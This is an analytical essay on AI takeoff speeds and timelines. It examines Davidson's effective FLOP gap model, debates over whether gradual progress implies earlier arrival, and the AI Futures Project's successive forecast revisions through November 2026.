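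One commenter on the essay restated the claim as "faster pre-takeoff growth rates imply shorter timelines" and called this obviously true. Another replied that the original claim sounds deeper than it is because it shifts between a trivial meaning and one that may be false. The arrival formula helps separate the two meanings. If the speedup in one case is at least as high as in another at every point along the same distance, the first case can't arrive later, and nobody disputes this. It is debatable whether gradual progress gives a higher speedup at every point over the same distance.

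### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the claim into a detailed model of AI progress. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority.

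The *effective FLOP gap* between these points is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the AI that can do everything than the AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess was 10,000. He estimated that, with 2020 algorithms, the weaker AI would take 10³² FLOP to train and the stronger one 10³⁶.

The evidence for the size of the gap was weak. Comparisons of intelligence and brain size suggested a gap of about 100-fold. Language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and Davidson expected real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do. If AI had to train on the hardest tasks with feedback that came after months instead of seconds, the gap would be more than 100,000-fold. He considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

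In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that several of these figures are lower limits on the gap, so Davidson should rely on the largest of them instead of settling near the middle. The reviewer also gave little weight to how quickly AI has crossed the human range within one activity, such as Go, because the gap depends on how much harder some kinds of work are than others. If the reviewer is right and the gap is larger, takeoff would take longer. But for the same final requirement, it would also start earlier, and full automation would come sooner.

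In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more of its tasks. If AI automates half of them, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output if AI keeps up with its share. AI can also do far more of its share than people did, and Davidson guessed that this could raise output by up to another factor of four. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research 2 to 8 times as productive, while automating 20% makes it 1.25 to 2 times as productive. Over the whole takeoff, automation makes progress about 2.5 times as fast.

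Useful AI also attracts money. The model assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that spending on chips, research and training runs then grows much faster.

Davidson's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median. Both forecasts used the same distribution for the training requirement. He estimated that help from weaker AI brought the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in training budgets by about two. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

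The model also estimates how the length of takeoff affects the date of full automation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), which explains the main lessons of his draft report, Davidson reported that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years if the difficulty of full automation stays the same.

The three years come from a rough calculation. During takeoff, AI makes progress about 2.5 times as fast, so two years of takeoff produce as much progress as five years without AI's help. If takeoff is two years shorter, the field has to make that progress before AI can help much, which takes five years instead of two.

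A narrow gap therefore makes early arrival less likely. Davidson concluded that for full automation not to arrive before 2060, the training requirement would probably have to be very high and the gap narrow, so that AI was of little use until it could do almost everything.

None of this is independent evidence for the claim, because Davidson built the mechanism into the model. In the model, capability rises smoothly with effective compute, and AI starts helping with research as soon as it is good enough. If those assumptions are right, the model gives a rough estimate of how much difference that help makes.

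### What "the same difficulty" means

The claim compares two futures in which human-level AI is equally difficult. The comments on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* show that the claim's conclusion depends heavily on what else is the same in both futures.

One commenter proposed a counterexample in which a sudden takeoff produces human-level AI tomorrow, sooner than any gradual takeoff could. Another commenter replied that the two futures differ in how hard human-level AI is to build. If it can arrive tomorrow, researchers already know enough to build it, whereas they don't if a gradual takeoff still lies ahead.

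In a more careful counterexample, an intermediate system that is half as difficult to build as human-level AI arrives after Y years, whether progress is sudden or gradual. If progress is sudden, human-level AI arrives at the same time. If progress is gradual, human-level AI would arrive after 1.5Y years without help from weaker AI. The commenter supposes this help saves a quarter of Y, so human-level AI arrives after 1.25Y years. If Y is 8, human-level AI arrives after 8 years with sudden progress and after 10 with gradual progress.

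The savings in this example are arbitrary. If AI's help saved more than half of Y, the gradual takeoff would still come first. But the example shows that either future can come first when the two share a halfway date instead of a total distance.

The disagreement is partly about the word "difficulty", which could mean a level of capability or the amount of research needed to reach it. In the counterexample, both futures reach the same capability, but in the sudden one the second half takes almost no research. The arrival formula measures D in years of unaided progress, so D is smaller in the sudden future and the claim doesn't apply. Someone who thinks of difficulty as a level of capability will see the example as refuting the claim.

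The answer also depends on which research effort is held fixed. A commenter asked whether the comparison should fix total effort, human effort or the way people decide how much to invest. If total effort each year, including AI's work, is fixed, every hour that AI contributes replaces an hour of human work, and both takeoffs arrive on the same date. Gradual progress means earlier arrival only if human effort stays about the same and AI's work adds to it.

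Another commenter suggested that the field might already have all the money and people it can use before AI becomes very helpful. Useful AI would then attract no extra resources that made a difference. This weakens the claim but doesn't overturn it, because AI can still do research itself. Davidson estimated that the direct and indirect effects of AI's work mattered about three times as much as faster growth in training budgets.

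Delays are a more serious problem for the claim. Davidson acknowledged that his model left out the time it takes to put new AI systems to use. With such a lag, weaker AI starts helping later than the model assumes, so takeoff is slower and full automation comes later, both without any change in the training requirement.

Bottlenecks can have a similar effect. Suppose again that D is 10, but the speedup rises gradually from 1 to only 2 because experiments or data limit research. Human-level AI then arrives in 7.2 years. If AI instead gave no help over the first half of the distance and then multiplied the pace by 10, human-level AI would arrive in 5.5 years. Gradual progress brings the date forward only to the extent that it speeds up research.

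The most recent forecasts show another way that slow takeoff can mean late arrival. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder. In August 2026 it changed its model to include the training needed before a company can benefit from better software, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. For any given date of the Automated Coder, a slower takeoff can only delay human-level AI. Christiano and Shlegeris's claim is about the help that comes before such a milestone, so it gives no reason to expect a slower takeoff afterward to bring human-level AI sooner.

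### Gradual research, sudden growth

The claim also depends on how forecasters measure gradualness. Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, but AI could speed up AI research for years without adding much to the world economy.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates. Economic growth could therefore speed up suddenly even if AI progress were gradual.

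In a reply, Christiano worked out when this would happen, using a simple model in which world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI's output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which, together with ordinary growth, is enough to double world output. The takeoff therefore barely counts as gradual.

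If AI's output grows faster than that, the takeoff fails the test. By Todd's calculation, the revenue of leading AI companies grew at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. If AI's output grew that fast, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI was producing only a sixth as much as people. Over the preceding four years, AI would have raised world output by only about 17%, so the takeoff would count as sudden.

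Such rapid growth may well not last, and revenue is only a rough measure of AI's output. Christiano expected other things to slow takeoff, especially that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, and that factories and computers take time to build. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he first proposed the test, with most of that probability close to the boundary between slow and fast.

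A commenter on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* suggested another reason why output could lag behind research. When progress is fast, a company may not bother to turn its current model into products, because a better one will replace it within months.

AI could therefore help with research early enough to bring human-level AI forward, and the takeoff could still count as sudden by Christiano's test. For predicting dates, it is better to define gradualness by how early AI starts to speed up research. By that measure, the takeoff is already partly gradual if METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

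Other writers use the term more loosely. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (Shlegeris, 2022) describes a slow takeoff as one in which AGI emerges when less capable AI is "already a really big deal". This definition is closer to the sense that matters here, although AI could be a big deal in customer service or advertising without helping much with research.

### Why gradualists often expect later dates

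Many people who expect a slow takeoff also expect human-level AI to take a long time. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to the statement that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He thought it misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the impact to come later, counting from today. The two sides expect superintelligence to come within reach at different dates because they have different beliefs about how intelligence improves with more computing power and better methods.

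Yudkowsky's objection is a reason not to use the claim to compare people who disagree about difficulty, though it doesn't refute the claim at a fixed difficulty. With the two speedup curves from the opening example, a gradual takeoff takes 0.39 years for each year of distance and a sudden one takes 0.91. The gradualist will therefore expect a later date if their estimate of the distance is more than 2.3 times the other person's. Estimates often differ by much more than that.

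*For every choice of AGI difficulty* explains why gradual progress and late arrival often go together. Someone who thinks each small improvement in AI is hard to achieve will expect AI to be partly useful for a long time. On this view, AI will have time to spread through the economy and the research field, so the takeoff will be gradual, but the many hard steps will still make arrival late.

A low threshold leads to the opposite combination, a takeoff that is both early and sudden. If fairly limited AI is enough to set off explosive growth, AI may reach that point before people have found many uses for it, so there would be little warning in the economy.

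Davidson's model shows the same pattern. When he lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Takeoff was faster as well as earlier because a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for 20% automation and for full automation. At a fixed requirement, however, faster takeoffs come later in the model.

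The two patterns are compatible. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the distance is equally likely to be 4 or 20 years of unaided progress, with a 90% chance of sudden takeoff if it is 4 years and a 90% chance of gradual takeoff if it is 20. The speedup curves are the same as before.

| Distance | Wait if takeoff is gradual | Wait if takeoff is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
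| 20 years | 7.8 years | 18.2 years |
| Average over both distances | 7.2 years | 5.1 years |

At either distance, a gradual takeoff reaches human-level AI in less than half the time a sudden one takes. But the average wait is longer for gradual takeoffs, because most of them happen when the distance is 20. If the forecaster learned only that takeoff would be gradual, they should expect human-level AI later than if they learned only that it would be sudden.

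Someone's reason for expecting gradual progress therefore determines how it should affect their forecast. If they learn that today's AI is speeding up research more than they thought, and their estimate of the distance to human-level AI doesn't change, they should expect an earlier date. If they expect gradual progress because the remaining problems now look more numerous and harder, their estimate of the distance has grown too, and the date may well move later.

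The argument also allows for human-level AI being both closer and more sudden than Davidson's model suggests. The reviewer of his report thought there was a good chance of this, because the model couldn't represent a new technique that quickly made existing AI much more capable. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which an AI writes out intermediate steps before answering.

### Does early arrival leave less unused compute?

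A related argument goes in the opposite direction, from the date of human-level AI to the speed of takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought takeoff would probably be slower if human-level AI came soon, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A *compute overhang* is computing power that existing AI doesn't use well but better AI could use immediately.

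Suppose researchers are missing one idea, and chips continue to accumulate while they look for it. When they find the idea, they can apply it on a huge scale, so capability rises suddenly. The longer the search takes, the larger the stock of chips and the more abrupt the rise. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the number of AI chips would grow almost 400-fold during a five-year delay.

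The essay adds that a ban on large training runs could create an overhang if chips kept improving in the meantime. It also suggests that companies could coordinate more easily on a slow takeoff while only a few lead the field. Its two writers reconstructed what they took to be OpenAI's reasoning, and neither was fully convinced by it. They wanted to explain why a company might hurry now to gain more time later, when powerful AI already exists and safety researchers can study it directly.

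In Davidson's model, by contrast, earlier arrival goes with faster progress. In 2023 he estimated that developers could increase the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. If human-level AI is easy enough to arrive early, developers can cross much of the effective FLOP gap by using a larger share of existing chips, and he guessed that this share could triple every year. If it arrives later, they would have to wait for better chips, better algorithms and new factories.

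He calculated that, without help from AI, crossing a gap of 10,000 would take about eight years if a larger share of chips supplied a factor of 10. With the same contribution from chips, crossing a gap of 100 would take two to three years. Early arrival therefore goes with a faster takeoff in his model, partly because so much computing power is still available.

These accounts disagree about what is holding AI back. If AI needs a new idea, as Byrnes believes, hardware accumulates while researchers look for it, so finding it earlier leaves less hardware unused. If the main obstacle is the amount of effective compute, developers use more chips as soon as they can afford them, and early arrival means they can still increase spending a great deal. In recent years, larger training runs have repeatedly produced better models, which favours the compute account for today's systems but is weaker evidence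 about a kind of AI that nobody has built.

Even if Altman is right about the overhang, hurrying might not be a good way to reduce it. One commenter on the essay pointed out that companies can bring the date forward but can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. A second commenter thought that governments could slow chip production more easily than software, since chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. Slowing chip production would shrink the overhang without bringing human-level AI forward.

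A third commenter estimated the effect of pausing AI development while hardware continued to improve. If hardware and algorithms contribute equally to progress, a six-month pause stops only half of it, and better hardware still provides three months' worth. Developers gain six months with the current level of AI but lose about three months at later stages, so human-level AI arrives about three months later than it would have without a pause. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much more useful time becomes during takeoff.

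### Which way the date moves

The table compares a gradual takeoff with a sudden one under each of the assumptions above. "Sudden" means that AI helps little with research until close to the milestone, except in the rows that begin from a fixed intermediate date.

| What stays the same | Which arrives first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance and human research effort | Gradual | Weaker AI adds to the research along the way |
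| Total distance, with investment already saturated | Gradual, by a smaller margin | AI still does research but attracts no more useful money or people |
| Total distance, but delays or bottlenecks make takeoff gradual | Either | The obstacles that lengthen takeoff also reduce AI's help |
| Total distance and total research effort, including AI's | Neither | AI's work only replaces human work |
| The date of AI that is halfway to the target | Sudden, unless AI's help saves enough time | The sudden takeoff covers the second half almost at once |
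| The date of the Automated Coder | Sudden | A longer takeoff after that date can only add to the wait |
| Nothing, because each forecaster estimates the distance separately | Often sudden | People who expect gradual progress often think the target is harder |

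## Building a complete forecast and revising it

To produce a date, a forecaster has to decide which milestone to predict, how far away it is, how AI's help with research will grow on the way, and what happens once AI takes over the research. The AI Futures Project has published five such forecasts since April 2025. Largely the same people made all five, so the revisions show how far each assumption can move a date.

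### AI 2027 and its most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of AI development from mid-2025 onward. In the story, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people had said what AI might do, but hardly anyone had worked through how events would unfold.

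Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model published with the scenario gave December 2028.

The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 11% to 2029, and spread the other 49% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median falls in 2029. Lifland had reason to expect this shape because he thought companies could not keep increasing investment and research staff so quickly beyond about 2029, so if AGI didn't arrive before then, the wait could be much longer.

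When the group published later dates that winter, newspapers compared the year it had originally considered most likely with its new median dates, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. This made the change look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the forecasters had been highly uncertain in April 2025 and still were.

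### Titotal's criticism of the curve

In mid-2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long criticism of the calculations behind the scenario, especially the curve for time horizons. In about 45% of the model's runs, each doubling of the horizon took less time than the one before. Every run also assumed that AI's help with research would speed up progress further. Titotal objected that these assumptions made growth much faster than past data supported, and that the length of task AI could do at the time hardly affected the result.

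Suppose the first doubling of an AI's horizon takes four and a half months, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. An AI that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches the milestone in 28 months, and one that starts at one second reaches it in 39 months. The weaker AI starts with a horizon 900 times shorter but arrives only 11 months later. If every doubling took four and a half months, the gap would be 44 months.

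The objection is serious because a forecast that barely depends on what AI can do now must depend mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. Lifland at first disagreed because titotal's own chart showed medians from 2027 to 2035 for different starting points. He later accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

Titotal also found that the curve in the group's published graph did not come from the model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge an error in the graph. They calculate that METR's 80% horizon had since grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model. The published curve therefore rose much too fast, while the model had been accurate so far. Less than a year of data is too little to confirm the model's shrinking doubling times, though, because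 most of their effect comes later.

### Less help on the way to full automation

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model represents the feedback between AI and research more explicitly. Effective compute determines how well AI can write code and how good its research taste is. Human and AI coders write code, which researchers use with computing power to run experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which in turn raise effective compute.

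Nobody knows the right numbers for many of these steps, so each forecaster gives a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value from each range, simulates the future, and repeats this many times. If the Automated Coder (AC) arrives by 2030 in 60% of the runs, the model's probability of AC by 2030 is 60%.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the new model puts the median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the April model did. Most of the change came from modelling AI's help with research differently, especially from assuming that AI would help less before it could do all of the coding. If full coding automation would take six years without AI's help, it would take three years if AI doubled the average pace of progress, but five if AI raised the pace by only 20%.

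The forecasters say these changes to the model affected their views more than anything they observed in the previous nine months. Kokotajlo's median for AC was now late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The April model's range of dates understated the full uncertainty because it could not account for mistakes in the model's design.

### A faster trend in April 2026

The next revision went the other way, this time mainly because of new measurements. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought the time horizon was doubling about every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he required for AC from three years to one.

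We can roughly estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters by assuming simple exponential growth. A horizon of three working years is about 12.6 doublings from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of one hour.

| Assumptions | Months from February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months, three working years needed | 69 |
| Doubling every 4 months, three working years needed | 50 |
| Doubling every 4 months, one working year needed | 44 |

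The faster doubling makes the date 19 months earlier, and the lower threshold makes it only 6 months earlier. The model's own dates are earlier than these because each doubling takes less time than the last and AI helps more over time.

The forecasters also cited evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers they respect at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did. These predictions are weak evidence, since people who work at AI companies may be unusually optimistic. But the forecasters point out that if nobody at the companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour.

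Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

Forecasters can also use a detailed scenario to make a different kind of forecast, by measuring how quickly events are following it and then stretching or compressing the rest to match. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the quantities in AI 2027 were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

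| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In the scenario, takeoff begins with full coding automation 21 months after publication and ends with superintelligence at 33 months. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

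The 65% figure combines very different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, whereas treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI's contribution to software research, which affects the date most directly, was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the scenario's start.

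By August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may come from their removing some old predictions from the calculation, although newer data had already raised the February estimate to about 75%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They also recorded some clear misses. They found no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects, and survey responses about how much AI mattered to the public had barely changed.

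In Naam's harsher comparison, AI 2027's time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario extrapolated its curve from results on METR's tidy test tasks, so these ratios combine the error in predicting test results with the error in treating them as a guide to real work. The grading compares the curve with METR's later tests, so it can detect only the first error.

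### Adjustments by hand in August

The August forecast added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue, but the dates changed little. Each forecaster also adjusted the model's output to account for things the model left out.

Kokotajlo moved the AC date one month earlier because of the scenario grading, and became slightly more confident because the different methods agreed. Lifland moved the date later because he thought the model might contain undiscovered mistakes, and that a shortage of suitable training data could slow progress more than in the model.

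Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. He also adjusted the time from AC to TED-AI. Because the model ignores the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, he capped this time in each run, choosing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the runs he also set a minimum of six months, in case some research steps can't go faster however much help there is.

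All of these adjustments are reasonable, but none follows from a formula. Lifland's experience shows how hard they are to judge. He had moved the first model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but three months later December 2028 looked better.

### A speedup the model had almost ruled out

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, AI's help with research had been one of the quantities furthest behind the scenario.

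This was unlikely under the model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 at under 4%.

The August estimates help explain why the probability was so low. On Kokotajlo's trend, coding uplift would reach only about 2.5 by mid-November. If coding is half of researchers' work, Redwood Research's formulas imply that overall progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast as without AI. An overall speedup of 1.7 would require a coding uplift of nearly 14, which Kokotajlo's trend would not reach until early 2028.

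This calculation leaves out AI's help in choosing experiments, which the full model includes. But Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift would be 20 at AC, so the calculation shows that a 1.7-fold speedup was plausible only if AI was already much closer to full automation than the forecasters believed. The forecasters looked for changes to the model's numbers or structure that would explain the surprise, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

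### Keeping only the runs that fit

Lifland and colleagues did not have time to rebuild the model, so they kept the same ranges for every input, ran the simulations, and discarded those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In a typical remaining run, AI's research taste matched that of the median human researcher by September 2026.

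They then added a second condition, that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, which is about what Redwood Research's low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview implies. The predicted date moved later, even though this condition has AI already helping in May, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had started lower and climbed faster. A higher figure for May means that the speedup has been growing more slowly, and extending that slower growth gives a later date.

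The effect is easy to reproduce by assuming that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially and passes 0.7 in mid-November.

| Speedup in May 2026 | Doubling time of speedup minus 1 | Date the speedup reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 months | February 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | April 2027 |
| 1.5 | 12.4 months | June 2028 |

A small change in the estimated speedup for last spring can therefore move the forecast by more than a year, and estimates for that period differ by at least that small amount. Taken literally, the April survey of Anthropic staff implies an overall speedup of about 1.76, which would mean the speedup has barely grown since then.

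Filtering also takes METR's figure as correct. Suppose that a forecaster fully trusted the original model, with its 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report such a speedup 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should believe in the speedup with a probability of

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

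Accepting METR's estimate therefore means accepting that the model was unreliable on this point. The model's most extreme runs may match November for the wrong reasons, so relying on them to predict what happens next is risky. The filtered median of February 2027 deserves less weight than the simpler calculations that Lifland and colleagues published with it.

### The simpler methods

Most of these methods extend one recent trend and leave out any further acceleration from automation.

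| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
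| Use Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for uplift per index point rest on different assumptions about how much AI was helping a year ago. If staff reports from that time are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help then, all of the speedup has appeared since, so the trend is steeper and the date is July.

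The latest date comes from the only method that relies directly on staff reports of labour uplift. Such reports tend to overstate it, but an exponential may grow too slowly as AI approaches full automation, so it isn't clear whether the date should be earlier or later. The five methods also overlap heavily, since nearly all of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's figures.

All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz thinks they were right to expect SAR sooner, but puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because METR's findings inside Anthropic were close to what the companies had been saying.

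The record gives this complaint some support. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, in August and again in November. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. This is only weak evidence of slow updating, and the December revision had gone the other way.

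### From AI research to everything else

Lifland and colleagues are less sure about TED-AI, giving probabilities from 35% to 65% that it arrives before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings on how far AI has automated AI research should have little effect on this part of the forecast. People who expect a long wait for human-level AI often accept that this automation is coming, but think that later progress will depend on collecting data in other fields. METR's findings give people who already held that view no reason to change it.

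The objection applies to the time between SAR and TED-AI. If METR's findings lead someone to expect SAR sooner, they should also expect TED-AI somewhat sooner, even if their estimate of the time between the two doesn't change. But the findings give no reason to think that time is short.

A variant of the AI Futures Project's model shows how much one assumption about research taste can matter. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides taste into predicting which small experiments will still work in large models and knowing whether a better score reflects something people want. Researchers can check the first ability by training a large model, but the second is much harder to check. In the original model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations, measured across human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The variant keeps that rate for the first ability but uses 0.5 standard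 deviations for the second.

With the lower rate, the variant predicts TED-AI in February 2029. With a rate of 3 for both abilities, it predicts June 2027, close to the July 2027 median that ronbodkin takes from the AI Futures Project. The two dates are 20 months apart, and no measurement yet shows which rate is right. At the 2025 pace, improving by 3 standard deviations would take one year at the higher rate and six years at the lower.

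### Comparing the five dates

The table shows why the group's first and latest forecasts are hard to compare. The year 2027 is prominent in both, but that doesn't by itself mean the group has returned to its original prediction.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kind of estimate | Date | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year | 2027 | Unclear |
| December 2025 | AC | Medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland | Late 2029 and early 2032 | Unclear |
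| April 2026 | AC | Medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | AC | Medians of three forecasters | November 2027 to January 2030 | Yes |
| November 2026 | SAR | Year in which arrival is more likely than not | 2027 | Yes |

The November forecast makes a much stronger claim than the one from April 2025. A most likely year may have only a 20% chance of being right, but the forecasters now give SAR a better than even chance of arriving in 2027. For TED-AI, the milestone closest to AGI, some of them give a probability above 50% and others below.

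Switching from AC to SAR also hides part of the change. Any SAR also qualifies as an AC, so SAR can't arrive first. A forecast of SAR in 2027 therefore implies AC by the end of 2027, while the August medians for AC were as late as January 2030.

The entries are marked "unclear" because the forecasters were inconsistent about slowdowns such as government intervention. The group's supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for them, but Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought much about the question and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdowns. Part of the difference between the April and August dates could therefore come from resolving this inconsistency.

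A forecast that assumes no slowdown has to be adjusted for the chance of one before it can predict what will actually happen. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 when nobody slows down, and there is a 20% chance that companies or governments will delay it beyond that year, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. In the same November post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, their own date would be too early.

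## Why researchers with the same evidence give different dates

In November 2026 forecasters could all read METR's assessment of Anthropic and see how far AI had come in mathematics that year. Some expected superintelligence in 2027, others expected it around 2040, and the median forecast from a panel of experts surveyed that spring was 2050. Some of these people disagreed about a particular step in the forecast, and others were predicting different events. Medians also exaggerate the disagreement, because a moderate difference in probability can put two forecasters' medians more than a decade apart.

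### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the feedback

On 27 November, Dwarkesh Patel published a podcast conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. As Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, explains, he had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he had thought they would. They differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. (Erdil's own words in the conversation were 10–20% over the next three years.)

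Erdil said the main difference was how much each of them believed in a software intelligence explosion. In his version, computing power stays roughly fixed, and so does data, apart from what AI generates. The feedback from AI improving AI software would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stopped, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely.

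Erdil doubts that the loop will keep going for long enough, which is compatible with AI already speeding up research a great deal. Naam goes further and thinks the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself at all. Most published estimates of the returns to research have ranges that extend below the threshold for acceleration, so they are consistent with Erdil's doubt.

Erdil's condition about data adds a second possible limit on the feedback. Even if AI researchers never ran short of computing power, they might lack records of how people do long and complicated work in other fields. Kokotajlo expects the feedback itself to remove this limit. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do to "melt away relatively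 quickly", leaving AI that can learn fast from any kind of experience.

Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on when AI will automate AI research and still give these probabilities. Suppose both thought there was a 75% chance of it happening early enough for an explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo would then need to give at least a 67% chance that the explosion follows in time, and Erdil about 27%. Benchmark scores can't settle that difference, because nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

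### How 30 percentage points become 12 years

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Yet both said that their probabilities for an explosion before 2029 were not hugely different.

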